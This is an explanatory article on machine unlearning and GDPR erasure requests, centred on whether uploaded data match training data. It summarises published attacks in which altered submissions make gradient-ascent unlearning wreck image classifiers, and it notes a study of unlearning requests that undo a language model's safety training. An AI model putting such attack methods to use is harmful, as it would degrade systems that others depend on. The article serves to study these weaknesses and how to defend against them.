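# Checking that data submitted for machine unlearning match the training data

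## What does an unlearning request contain, and why must its data match the training data?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, entitles people in certain cases to have an organisation delete their personal data. In February 2026 the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, described this as one of the most frequently exercised GDPR rights, though the EDPB was referring to personal data in general, not AI models.

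Removing an example from a trained model is harder than deleting a row from a database. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which can number in the billions, a little at a time, and each example affects many of them slightly. The operator (whoever runs the model and carries out the requests) therefore has to change the parameters, which requires knowing which examples to remove. Sometimes the requester uploads a copy of the data, such as a portrait that a developer used to train a face recognition system. This copy is the submission. It matters whether the submission is identical to the copy in the training set, because several common methods compute the change to the model from the uploaded file itself.

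### The definition and its assumption

Call the training set D. The forget set F holds the examples that the request asks the operator to remove, and the retain set R holds everything else in D. Unlearning is then a function U that takes the trained model, with parameters θ, and the forget set, and returns a new model:

θ′ = U(θ, F), where F lies inside D

The result of unlearning is compared with the model that the developer would have got by training on R alone. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give different models. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the strict version of the goal as producing a model that follows the same probability distribution as models trained on R.

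This goal is narrower than the word "forget" suggests. The model has to lose only what it would not have learned without the deleted data. As *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out, a model that has unlearned a photograph may still classify it correctly, if a model trained only on the other photographs would also do so.

The definition of unlearning makes little sense unless F lies inside D, but *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) observed that researchers rarely ask what happens when this condition fails. A photograph that the developer never used has left no trace in θ, and "D without this photograph" is just D, so the model that the operator already has is the right answer to the request. Strictly, the same holds for an altered copy of a photograph in D, because the copy is a different example to the training procedure, however similar the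 two look to a person.

### Exact unlearning

The obvious way to unlearn data is to delete the forget set from the training data and retrain the model. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, a report for the EDPB, judges that retraining implements the right to erasure effectively and works well for small models. Large models are harder to retrain because they require so much computation. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, cite an estimate that training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, takes 34 days on 1,024 Nvidia A100 processors.

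A cheaper route to the same guarantee is SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". Before training, the developer splits D into K separate shards, so that each example sits in exactly one of them, and trains a sub-model on each shard. The finished model combines the sub-models:

w = Agg(w¹, w², …, wᴷ)

When a request arrives for data in shard j, the operator removes them from that shard, retrains the sub-model wʲ on what is left and combines the sub-models again. With twenty equal shards, this takes roughly a twentieth of the work of retraining on all the data. Slicing the shards further saves more. Shrishak adds that a developer can put the data that people are most likely to withdraw into one shard, so that fewer shards need retraining later. However, the developer must plan all this before training starts and must keep the data.

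In both full retraining and SISA, the operator uses the submitted data only to find the stored record, then removes that record and trains on the rest. The operator doesn't use the submitted values in the training calculation. If the operator finds no record to remove, the training data stay the same.

### Approximate unlearning and the gradient ascent step

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model's parameters instead of retraining it, aiming for a model close to the one retraining would have produced. Some of these methods estimate each example's influence from second derivatives of the error, which is hard for large networks and may also require the training set. Others need much less, such as one Shrishak describes that deliberately makes the model misclassify the requester's data points. The operator needs only the model and the submitted points to run it.

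*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that no method using only the model and the forget set can come close to retraining for every dataset and every request while keeping the model useful. As a toy example, suppose the "model" is the median of the training numbers. The sets {4, 5, 6} and {0, 5, 6} both have the median 5, but removing the 6 changes their medians to 4.5 and 2.5. Someone who knows only the old median and the number 6 cannot tell which new median is correct.

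Gradient ascent is among the most popular of the approximate methods. In ordinary training, the computer measures the model's error ℓ on an example with input x and label y. It then works out the gradient ∇ℓ, the direction in which a change of the parameters raises the error fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent moves them along the gradient instead, so that the model gets worse on the example. For a submission S of n examples, one step is

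θ′ = θ + (η/n) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ; x, y), summed over the examples (x, y) in S

where η sets the length of the step. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, with forget sets of 10 to 100 images, a single step of this kind was the whole unlearning procedure.

The definition uses the forget set F, but the operator computes the step from S, the data the requester uploaded. Take a model with two parameters, θ = (1, 1), which predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and let the error be half the squared difference between prediction and label. The gradient is then (prediction − label) · x, so the step adds the input values to the parameters, scaled by η and by the difference between prediction and label. Suppose the training example was x = (1, 0) with the label 0.8, and η is 0.5. The prediction is 1, the difference is 0.2, and the step moves θ to (1.1, 1). If the requester instead uploads (1, 0.3) with the same label,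 the prediction is 1.3, the difference is 0.5, and θ moves to (1.25, 1.075). The first parameter has moved two and a half times as far as it should have, and the second has moved when it should have stayed at 1.

A real network involves more arithmetic, but the result depends on the submitted values in the same way. Huang and colleagues used this dependence to cut the accuracy of two image classifiers to below 4 per cent by submitting pictures that looked like the originals. Common variants of gradient ascent add a second term, computed on the retain set, to protect the model's performance there, but they still compute the forget term from the submitted data.

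### Three ways to designate the data

A requester can identify the data to remove by giving a record number, uploading a copy, or describing it. These methods differ in how much of the requester's own input reaches the model.

An operator can use a record number, account name, web address or another identifier to find its own stored copy of the data. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, gives the example of a developer who has scraped so many web pages that searching them by keyword is very difficult. The developer could keep an index of the addresses it scraped and ask people for the addresses of the pages concerned. The unlearning step then uses the stored copy rather than anything the requester typed. This works only if the developer has kept the data and the index, and CNIL reads the GDPR as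 not requiring developers to keep every address.

Uploaded copies can serve two purposes. CNIL recommends letting people send in an image, an audio recording or a video so that the operator can find them in the training data. In the service that Hu and colleagues describe, the server instead unlearns the uploaded data itself, and here the need for a match is greatest. Shrishak mentions a variant for face recognition in which the requester's own device extracts numerical features from the photographs and sends only these to a central server, which then prunes that person from the model. The server therefore receives no picture that it could compare with the training data.

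Some requests only describe the data to be forgotten, by naming a person or a work. IBM's Indonesian explainer, *Mengajar model bahasa besar untuk “melupakan” konten yang tidak diinginkan*, recounts how Microsoft researchers tried to make Meta's language model Llama2-7b forget the Harry Potter books. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model originally answered "the main protagonist of J. K. Rowling's novels"; afterwards it described a British actor, writer and director. Such a request contains no values to compare with a record, so the operator first has to decide which training examples it covers. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) requires a precisely specified forget set, so under its definition the description is not an unlearning request until that decision is made. CNIL suggests a partial solution for language models, in which the developer can ask the requester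 for the prompts they believe reveal the memorised data.

### Why an operator might hold no training data

An operator with the whole training set could look the data up and ignore the uploaded values, but not every operator has it. Keeping a full copy takes storage, which Huang and colleagues treat as a practical constraint. Data protection rules also encourage operators to keep less data. CNIL holds that an organisation that cannot identify the people in its training data need not keep those data just to answer later requests. It also holds that the organisation need not keep the faces in photographs for that purpose if the duty to minimise data requires blurring them.

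*Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model from the distributor who passes it on and the host who offers it as a service. One company may fill all three roles, or each may belong to a different company. Hu and colleagues assume a split in which the developer has the training data and the host has only the model and a test set. They argue that users may not want the host to store their data, and that a host without such data can comply with the law more easily. Both reasons are plausible, but their supporting example is weaker, because the 1.2 billion euro fine that Meta received in May 2023 was for transferring data to the United States, not for storing them as a host.

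Unlearning methods that need direct access to the forget set F may prolong people's exposure, because someone must keep holding their data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) raises this concern and proposes a method that doesn't need F. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, an operator who has saved the gradient for the full training set D can subtract the gradient for the retain set R and use the result in place of the gradient for F. This requires the retain set and some information saved from training, so a host that received only the finished model cannot use the method.

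Operators without the original training data depend most on uploaded copies, but they have little to check those copies against unless somebody saved a fingerprint or some other trace of each training example.

### Who is asking, what they sent, and what happened afterwards

An unlearning request raises three questions that are easy to confuse: who is making the request, whether the submitted data match a training record, and whether the data's influence was actually removed from the model.

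Identity checks concern the requester. CNIL allows an organisation to demand proof that the data belong to the applicant only when it has reasonable doubts. But a genuine data owner can submit an altered file. Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker is either a malicious user who is entitled to make requests or someone who has taken over such a user's account.

To check for a match, the operator compares the submitted file with the record from training time or a trace of that record. This doesn't verify who submitted the file, so a stranger with an exact copy would pass.

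Erasure verification comes after the unlearning, and here the requester or an auditor is the one who doubts the operator. Xue and colleagues divide the tests into those that study the model's answers and those that examine its parameters, and note that a model can pass one test and fail another. A common choice is membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training set. If the guesses are right about half the time, no better than chance, testers count the deletion as a success. Shrishak considers this unreliable, since a well-built model resists such guessing even if nobody has deleted anything.

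Unlearning can fail even when the submitted data match the training data exactly. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested six unlearning methods on TOFU, a standard benchmark that includes forget sets, which specify the data to remove. According to a Taiwanese news report on the study, *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026), adversarial prompts still recovered the supposedly forgotten information in 72.8 to 84.3 per cent of attempts on models unlearned by fine-tuning, compared with 87.5 per cent without any unlearning.

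### Unlearning on request in 2026

Operators do little machine unlearning so far, and CNIL's guidance of 5 January 2026 treats it as a promising field of research. The guidance names retraining and output filters as the two main techniques for honouring people's rights over a model. Retraining is more effective, but CNIL recommends filters where it would be disproportionate, although they leave the data in the model. Operators may collect requests and retrain periodically, with one month to respond and two more for complex or numerous requests. They may in principle refuse a request when, for example, a public figure asks a large language model's developer to erase them and retraining would cost too much.

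Other accounts from the year agree. Graßhoff and colleagues concluded in June that many GDPR requirements on erasure are still technically impossible to meet in models. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) describes existing unlearning methods as not yet suitable for routine use in large production systems. In the Society for Computers & Law's *When a Client Asks You to Correct What AI Says About Them*, a reputation manager reports that OpenAI has a portal where people can ask it to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's responses, and that the portal works by suppressing outputs. Laboratories are still testing whether unlearning withstands determined questioning. For example, Microsoft Research published its own account of the TOFU study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), on 30 November.

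Services that let the public upload files to be unlearned seem to exist mainly in research papers. Hu and colleagues modelled theirs on a Google interface for deleting users' records from an analytics database, which is much simpler than unlearning. In 2024, Huang and colleagues thought the immediate risk from malicious requests was low because hardly anyone had deployed unlearning, and the sources from 2026 give little reason to revise that view.

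## What can altered data do to a model once they are accepted?

A small alteration to one submitted example usually moves the model's parameters only slightly from their correct values. But a few dozen altered examples can ruin a model if they all push the parameters in the same direction. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues prove this for a linear model simple enough to work through by hand.

### A linear model that unlearns perfectly

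Each training example in the theorem consists of a list of d numbers, x, and a label y, which is either +1 or −1. The model is another list of d numbers, h. Training multiplies each example by its label and adds up the results:

h = Σ y·x, summed over the training set D

To classify an example, the model multiplies the lists h and x entry by entry and adds up the products. The sign of this total, the inner product ⟨h, x⟩, is the prediction.

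The operator unlearns by subtracting y·x for each submitted example. If the examples are genuine, the result is the sum over the retain set R, which is exactly the model that retraining would have produced. The subtraction takes very little computation.

Suppose a requester adds a perturbation e to an example x and submits x + e. The operator then subtracts y·x + y·e. Subtracting y·x removes the example as intended, but e was never part of the training sum, so subtracting y·e leaves −y·e in the model.

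Perturbations in random directions would add up slowly. The requester in the theorem gives each one the length ε and turns it so that y·e points along h. Every altered copy then pulls the model back by ε, and after m copies the operator is left with

h′ = (Σ y·x over R) − mε · h/‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The theorem assumes that the examples have a length close to 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another, as random lists with very many entries are. By Pythagoras's theorem, n perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length √n. A model trained on 400 examples thus has a length of only about 20, and 40 perturbations of length 0.5, all pointing the same way, are as long as the whole model.

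The effect on a retained example follows from its score, y⟨h′, x⟩, which is positive when the model classifies it correctly. The sum over R contributes about 1 to the score, because the example is itself part of that sum and the others are almost perpendicular to it. The perturbations take away mε/√n, which leaves

score ≈ 1 − mε/√n

The score turns negative once m exceeds √n/ε, which is 40 copies when n = 400 and ε = 0.5. With 60 copies the score is about −0.5, and the model misclassifies all 340 retained examples. The requester needs to know h and their own examples, but nothing about anyone else's data.

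The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the inputs follow a normal distribution, a linear rule determines the labels, and the forget set is a random part of the training set. Each example must also have far more entries than there are examples. The theorem requires n < √(d/log(d/β)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of entries in each, and β is the probability that the theorem's conclusions fail. For 400 examples and β = 0.01, d has to exceed about three million, roughly a thousand times the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph. With so few examples for its size, the model fits its training data but doesn't classify new data well.

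A change of ε = 0.5 is also not subtle, since it is half the length of an example. At ε = 0.1, the requester would need 200 copies, half of the training set. The necessary share shrinks as the training set grows, and with 10,000 examples it is one tenth at the same ε.

Huang and colleagues caution that the theorem gives no specific insight into neural networks. In the linear model, the damage grows with the number of copies, but the gradient ascent step in their experiments averages over the submission, so sending more images doesn't by itself make the step larger. They suspect that neural networks are vulnerable instead because a small change in the pixels can cause a much larger change in the gradient.

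### Over-unlearning

Hu and colleagues had already demonstrated the problem in neural networks in a 2024 paper for the security conference NDSS. They call it over-unlearning, which means that the model loses more than it would have if the requester had submitted the genuine data. They compare against genuine data because normal unlearning also lowers accuracy somewhat. In their example, a classifier recognises 90 per cent of dogs, and 88 per cent after unlearning some genuine dog pictures. If altered versions of the same pictures bring it down to 80 per cent, the additional 8 points are over-unlearning.

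Their attacker can send images to the finished model and see the probability it gives each class, but can't see the parameters. In the main experiments, the operator uses a method that raises the model's error on the submitted images by gradient ascent while lowering its error on images of random noise. The aim is to overwrite what the model learned from the submitted images with the noise.

The simpler of their two attacks blends a picture from another class into each submitted picture, for example a faint cat into an aeroplane, to try to make the model unlearn cats as well. They tested it on three standard photograph collections: CIFAR-10 (ten classes), CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and STL-10 (ten classes, larger pictures). On CIFAR-10, 400 blended aeroplanes lowered accuracy on cats by at most 1.4 percentage points more than normal unlearning did, and 2,000 lowered it by 8.1 points. Blending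 in birds, horses or ships instead lowered accuracy on those classes by 0.2 points or less. On the other two collections, they saw no effect on the blended-in class.

Hu and colleagues therefore regard blending as a naive method that works only on simple tasks. However, their appendix shows that on CIFAR-10, accuracy over all ten classes was 65.0 per cent after unlearning with 2,000 blended images, compared with 78.7 per cent after normal unlearning. This loss was slightly larger than the one caused by their more advanced attack. The damage evidently fell mostly on classes other than the attacker's target.

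The advanced attack moves each picture towards the model's decision boundary, the border in the space of possible pictures where the predicted class changes. One version stops just short of the border and the other goes just across it. The changes to the pictures are hard for a person to see. Hu and colleagues reason that the model is least certain about pictures near the border, and that unlearning them therefore shifts the border more.

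Unlearning 400 such pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 reduced the model's accuracy on aeroplanes from 87.8 per cent to about 29.5 per cent, whereas normal unlearning reduced it to 81.7 per cent. With 2,000 pictures, accuracy fell to about 2 per cent. The attacker could also influence what the model mistook aeroplanes for. When Hu and colleagues moved 2,000 pictures towards the border with cats but not across it, the model labelled 378 of the 1,000 aeroplanes in the test set as cats, compared with 5 after normal unlearning.

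Overall accuracy changed much less, and on CIFAR-100 it hardly changed at all. It was 49.7 per cent after normal unlearning of 200 apple pictures, and 49.1 or 49.2 per cent with the altered pictures. A single class makes up only a hundredth of the test set, so even wiping it out completely lowers overall accuracy by at most one point. In a related test, Hu and colleagues moved the apples towards sweet peppers. The model recognised 54 of the 100 apples in the test set after normal unlearning, but only between 2 and 5 after the altered submission. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would probably miss this drop.

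On CIFAR-10, overall accuracy with 400 pictures was 5.8 points lower than after normal unlearning. By the same arithmetic, lower accuracy on aeroplanes accounts for about 5.2 of those points. With 2,000 pictures, overall accuracy was about 12 points lower, of which aeroplanes explain about 7, so the harm had spread to other classes.

On STL-10, unlearning 200 pictures that had been moved to just short of the border left overall accuracy at 49.5 per cent, close to the 50.2 per cent after normal unlearning. Accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent when the pictures had been moved just across the border.

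The network's architecture also made a difference. On CIFAR-10, 400 altered pictures lowered the overall accuracy of a VGG-type network by almost 6 points, but that of a ResNet by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that more accurate models may be more vulnerable, since their VGG was the more accurate of the two, but two networks are too few to support that. Both were also fairly weak classifiers, with accuracies of 79.3 per cent (VGG) and 69.4 per cent (ResNet) after normal unlearning.

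### Searching for the most damaging submission

Shifting pictures towards the decision boundary is a rule of thumb for harming the model. Huang and colleagues had their attacker search directly for changes that damage it. Unlearning is a calculation on the submitted pixels, so an attacker who knows the model and the unlearning method can work out how each pixel affects the model's error on the retained data after unlearning. The attacker then adjusts the pixels little by little to raise that error. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to mislead an existing classifier, these pictures are altered to damage a model that the operator has yet to produce.

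Attackers can use altered data to cause general or targeted damage. General damage lowers accuracy across all examples, while targeted damage lowers it on a chosen set, such as one class, without lowering it on the rest.

The experiments used two models. One was a ResNet-18 from a public unlearning competition in 2023, trained on CIFAR-10. The other was a larger ResNeXt-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The attacker submitted 10, 20, 50 or 100 images, and ten images are 0.02 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set.

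Unlearning genuine images did almost no harm. Depending on the number of images unlearned, the CIFAR-10 model still classified 97.9 to 99.4 per cent of the retained images and 86.9 to 88.3 per cent of the test images correctly. When an attacker with full access to the model (the "white-box" case) submitted altered images, test accuracy fell to as low as 3.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 per cent on ImageNet. Random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give 10 per cent.

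The table shows the average loss of accuracy on the retained images compared with normal unlearning, in percentage points, over five random forget sets of each size. For the last column, the attacker prepared the images on a different model.

| Images submitted | CIFAR-10, full access | ImageNet, full access | CIFAR-10, black-box | ImageNet, black-box | CIFAR-10, prepared on another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
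| 10 | 90.7 | 32.0 | 39.0 | 69.0 | 48.4 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 79.6 | 27.0 | 59.5 | 29.4 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 15.6 | 55.8 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 11.9 | 26.4 | 3.6 |

For each forget set, Huang and colleagues tried several versions of the attack and kept the most damaging result, so their figures apply to an attacker who can do the same. This takes little computing time. With full access, one run took a little over a minute on a data-centre graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and between 13 and 29 minutes for ImageNet. The figures are not an upper limit on the damage, though. With ten ImageNet images, the attacker with full access did less damage on average than the one with restricted access, despite knowing everything the other knows, so the search must have missed more harmful submissions.

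Huang and colleagues also targeted individual classes on CIFAR-10, greatly reducing the model's accuracy on whichever class they chose while keeping the loss of accuracy on the other classes below 10 per cent.

They also tested two of the gradient ascent variants with a term to protect the retained data. One term keeps the error on those data low, and the other keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. Neither term helped, and the largest losses on retained images were still between 89 and 97 points. The attack worked about as well when the attacker prepared images for one of the three methods and the operator used another, with losses of 91 to 94 points for 20 images.

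These results are weaker evidence against the protective terms than they seem. Unlearning consisted of a single step from the original model. At that starting point, the term that penalises changes in the model's predictions was at its minimum, so its gradient was zero. The term for the error on the retained data can't have contributed much either, because the model already classified nearly all of those images correctly. All three methods therefore took nearly the same step, which would also explain why the attacks transferred so well between them. The protective terms would start to matter only from a second step.

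### How much access does an attacker need?

Few outsiders have a model's parameters, so the black-box results matter more for a public service. The term "black-box" covers different kinds of access in the two papers. In Hu and colleagues' paper, the attacker sees the probabilities that the deployed model gives for a picture, which many services show to any customer. In Huang and colleagues' paper, the attacker can find out what the error on the retained data would be after unlearning any trial submission, and uses many such results to improve the images. A real service would have to carry out each trial request and report the resulting error, which seems unlikely.

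Even with this help, the attack on CIFAR-10 was much weaker than with full access, and it weakened further as the number of images grew. The search has to adjust every pixel of every image, and searches without gradients work poorly when there are many values to adjust. On ImageNet the results varied widely. With 50 images, the average loss was 55.8 points and the standard deviation was 45.6, which suggests that some submissions destroyed the model and others had almost no effect.

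The paper gives inconsistent figures for the damage the black-box attack did on CIFAR-10. The abstract of the first version, from 2024, gives a test accuracy of 8.5 per cent after the attack, and the text mentions a loss of up to 89.6 points on the retained images. The results table shows maximum losses of 42.1 points on the retained images and 38.0 on the test images. The abstract that Huang and colleagues published with the ICLR 2025 version still gives 8.5 per cent. The table is the safer guide because it breaks the results down by the number of images and gives averages as well as maxima. Normal unlearning left the model at about 87 per cent accuracy on the test images, so a loss of 38 points, though serious, would leave it at about 49 per cent.

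An attacker may not need to query the operator's model. Huang and colleagues trained a second ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, used it to prepare altered images and submitted them to the competition model. Ten images lowered the competition model's accuracy by 48.4 points on average and 68.0 at most. With 100 images, the average drop was 3.6 points. The two models shared an architecture and a set of training images, which made the transfer easier. A person who contributed a few portraits to a commercial system would not know the architecture or the other people's pictures.

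The attacker doesn't need to start from real training images either. Black-box attacks that started from random pixels lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by up to 67.1 points, more than those that started from real training images. Attacks that started from CIFAR-100 pictures lowered it by up to 30.7 points. But an operator can recognise these submissions much more easily than subtly altered copies of real training images, because they resemble nothing in the training set. Most of the six checks that Huang and colleagues tried on the altered copies failed.

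Hu and colleagues needed 400 images to cripple one class, while Huang and colleagues needed ten to cripple a whole model. Part of the reason must be that Huang and colleagues searched for damage directly and with full access. But the networks, the unlearning methods and the size of the unlearning step also differed, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

### Later tests and untested methods

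*Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to an independent test of the attack by Hu and colleagues. It presents a new attack and compares it with nine earlier ones, including the method of moving pictures to the decision boundary. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues ran each attack on CIFAR-100, with 5 per cent of the data unlearned, against five unlearning methods, including SISA, the sharded form of retraining.

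Under the boundary attack, test accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 1 to 4 points, depending on the unlearning method. This fits the weak overall effect that Hu and colleagues found on CIFAR-100. However, the fall is measured from the model's accuracy before unlearning, and removing 5 per cent of the data might reduce accuracy somewhat even without an attack. The attack was more successful at its narrower aim of getting the model to put targeted inputs into the class the attacker wanted. The share of these inputs put into that class rose from less than 2 per cent before unlearning to between 68 and 82 per cent afterwards.

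It's doubtful whether this test involved altered copies in the same sense. Zhou and colleagues study attackers who plant harmful examples in the training set and later ask the operator to remove them, so the submission matches the training data. The result for SISA suggests that they tested the earlier attacks in the same way. An altered copy can't enter SISA's calculation, which uses only stored records, yet the attack succeeded 79 per cent of the time. Their figures probably show that removing carefully chosen training data can do harm, which is a different problem from accepting altered copies. The nine earlier attacks don't include the one from *Unlearn and Burn*, whose results seem to have no published replication so far.

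Other unlearning methods might respond differently to altered data. Huang and colleagues name task vectors as one method they did not test. *Not All Wrong Is Bad* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) describes another method. For each image in the forget set, the operator finds the nearest adversarial example, a slightly changed picture that the model gets wrong, and trains the model further on those examples. This keeps the changes to the model close to the forgotten images and maintains accuracy on test images. Hu and colleagues' attacker moves pictures to the same border region, but does so to damage the model. Keeping changes local might also limit the effect of an altered submission, but the reported results are for genuine forget sets, such as a random tenth of CIFAR-10.

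The experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues all use image classifiers that are small by current standards. Separate work on language models includes *Refusal Is Not an Option* (2025), which examines whether seemingly legitimate unlearning requests can undo a model's safety training.

Neither group attacked a service in actual use, where the attack could be considerably weaker if the operator processes requests from several people together. In the experiments, every image in the unlearning step came from the attacker. If the step averages over 100 images and the attacker supplied ten of them, the altered images have only a tenth of the weight in the average. Neither group tested how much damage the attack would still do in that case.

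## Why does checking who is asking not show what was submitted?

Before accepting an upload, an operator can check that the requester controls a certain account, is the person they claim to be, or once contributed training data. All three checks would give the same result if the requester uploaded a different file, so none of them shows whether the file matches the training data.

### What each identity check establishes

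An operator typically checks that someone controls an account by sending a link or code to the email address or phone number on file. Anyone who can read the message passes, including a thief who has taken over the account. An identity document ties the request to a named person but doesn't show that this person appears in the training data.

Of the checks on a requester, confirming that they contributed data comes closest to checking the submission itself. If the developer kept a list of contributors, the operator can look the requester up. But the list shows only that the requester supplied some data before training. The upload is a new file, which the requester may have edited before submitting it.

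The attackers in the two main studies would pass all three checks. Hu and colleagues' attacker is an "authorized unlearning user", someone who once contributed training data and may now withdraw them. Huang and colleagues also describe an attacker on the data owner's side, and assume that this attacker has some of the training examples. They consider this reasonable because a data owner who contributed to training would naturally have them. Contributing data thus gives the attacker both the right to make a request and the original pictures to alter.

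A contribution check keeps out some attackers, such as a stranger who submits random pixels. If the operator knows that someone contributed twelve photographs, it can also refuse a thirteenth. But limiting how many files each person can submit gives little protection when ten altered images can be enough to ruin a classifier. Knowing who sent each file also helps the operator bar an attacker afterwards, if it can work out which request did the damage.

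A host without the training data, as in Hu and colleagues' set-up, has nothing to compare a submitted file with, even if it is certain who sent it.

### Impersonation

Identity checks have often failed even to confirm who is asking. Most of the evidence comes from access requests, in which people use their GDPR right to obtain a copy of their personal data. An impersonator can use such a request to steal the data. In the experiments of *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020), 51 organisations required no further information if the request came from the email address that the person had used to sign up, so anyone who had broken into the mailbox could have obtained the data.

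Other organisations did check who was asking. Ten told the requester to write from the original address, six asked for an identity document, and five sent a confirmation message to the original address. Three asked questions that the account holder should be able to answer, and two wanted the request to come from inside the website. All these checks concern the person or the account. Some organisations nevertheless sent the victim's data to an unfamiliar address after the researchers explained that the request concerned another account.

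*Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?* (2022) reviewed four studies of impersonation and concluded that organisations still used weak authentication. The attacks worked even when a data protection officer, the person responsible for an organisation's compliance, checked the requester's identity.

By January 2025, regulators were also worried about excessive checks. The EDPB (2025) reported that some organisations across Europe found it hard to confirm who was making an access request, while others demanded further proof from nearly everyone. One national authority found that 70 per cent of the organisations it surveyed did not answer access requests orally because they could not authenticate the person. The survey relied on organisations' own reports of their procedures and didn't repeat the impersonation experiments, so it can't show whether forged requests now succeed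 less often.

Impersonation matters for unlearning mainly because a stranger could have someone else's data removed. An impersonator could also make an access request first and obtain a genuine copy of the victim's data. If they submitted that copy unchanged, it could pass even a strict comparison with the training record. Better authentication would help prevent impersonation, but it wouldn't stop a real contributor from altering their own pictures.

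### When every identifier matches

An operator might also check whether the submission refers to a real training record by comparing its file name, user number and label with the developer's index. A match shows which record the requester means, but it doesn't show that the picture is the one used in training, because the requester can type in any of these details and can edit the picture without changing them.

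An example is a two-by-two-pixel greyscale picture, with brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white. The label 1 means the picture shows the account holder.

| | Training record | Submission |
|---|---|---|
| User number | 4471 | 4471 |
| File name | portrait_03 | portrait_03 |
| Label | 1 | 1 |
| Dimensions | 2 × 2 | 2 × 2 |
| Pixel values | 0.50, 0.25, 0.75, 0.10 | 0.48, 0.27, 0.73, 0.12 |

Every entry matches except the pixel values, each of which differs by 2 per cent of the brightness range. Suppose the model multiplies the four values by the parameters 1, −1, 1 and −1 and adds up the results. Its prediction is then

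0.50 − 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.90 for the training record

0.48 − 0.27 + 0.73 − 0.12 = 0.82 for the submission

This example uses the same error and gradient ascent step as the earlier two-parameter example, so the step grows with the size of the difference between prediction and label. That difference is −0.10 for the training record and −0.18 for the submission. Including the effect of the slightly different pixel values, the step computed from the submission is about 1.8 times as long as the correct one. An operator that compared only the first four rows of the table would accept the file.

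The published attacks also leave the label unchanged. Huang and colleagues' search procedure changes only the pixels and returns them with the original labels. Hu and colleagues expect that a server may examine both the picture and its label, so they want an altered picture to look normal. They also note that its label may have to match the deployed model's prediction.

An identifier reveals something about the content only if someone computed it from the content, as with a cryptographic hash, or if the operator can use it to fetch a stored original. A user number or an ordinary file name would be the same whatever a picture showed.

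### Does the GDPR require a copy?

Article 17, the right to erasure, doesn't require the person to supply a copy of the data. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the right applies on any of six grounds, such as when the person has withdrawn consent, or when the organisation no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. The organisation can refuse under any of five exceptions, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. These rules concern the data the organisation holds and why it holds them.

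Article 12(6) lets an organisation ask for additional information when it has reasonable doubts about the requester's identity. In its report on access, the EDPB says the demand should be proportionate to the type of data, the nature and context of the request, and the damage that improper disclosure could cause. The organisation should decide case by case and be able to demonstrate its doubts. Asking everyone for an identity document may be excessive processing of personal data. As worded, Article 12(6) gives an operator no basis for demanding a better copy of a photograph from someone whose identity is not in doubt.

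Article 11 covers organisations that cannot tell which data belong to whom, and excuses them from collecting or keeping extra information just to identify people later. If an organisation can show that it cannot identify the requester, the right to erasure doesn't apply unless the person provides additional information that makes identification possible. This could be a photograph, but Article 11 doesn't prescribe any particular kind of information, so a web address or a record number might do just as well.

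None of the three articles, then, requires people to supply a copy before their data can be erased. Many people couldn't supply one anyway. Someone whom a stranger photographed in the street may never have had the file that a developer later scraped. Because no copy is required, an operator that rejects an altered upload must still erase the person's data if it holds the data, can find them by other means and has no ground for refusal.

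A requester without the file could ask the developer for a copy under the right of access. The EDPB lists it as good practice to let people make an access request first if they want to know which data an erasure would cover. The requester could then send the copy to a separate host that carries out the unlearning. However, the copy may differ from the training file, so an honest requester could submit a file that doesn't match. The EDPB found that some organisations provide only a compilation of the personal data and never extracts from the original documents. A developer might also blur other people's faces in a video before releasing it.

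### What regulators found in 2025

In 2025, thirty-two data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questions. Most had received no requests in the previous two years, according to the EDPB, and about 70 per cent received fewer than ten a year.

The EDPB identified seven recurring problems:

- missing or outdated internal procedures
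- inadequate staff training
- too little information for the public
- misuse of the exceptions
- unclear retention periods
- data left in back-ups
- poor anonymisation used in place of deletion

The list includes neither identity checks nor false copies. The closest finding is that some organisations had trouble working out which data a request covered and sometimes asked the person to specify them. In the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026), German authorities add that organisations often struggle to find every place where they store someone's data, partly because records are scattered across paper files, databases and other systems.

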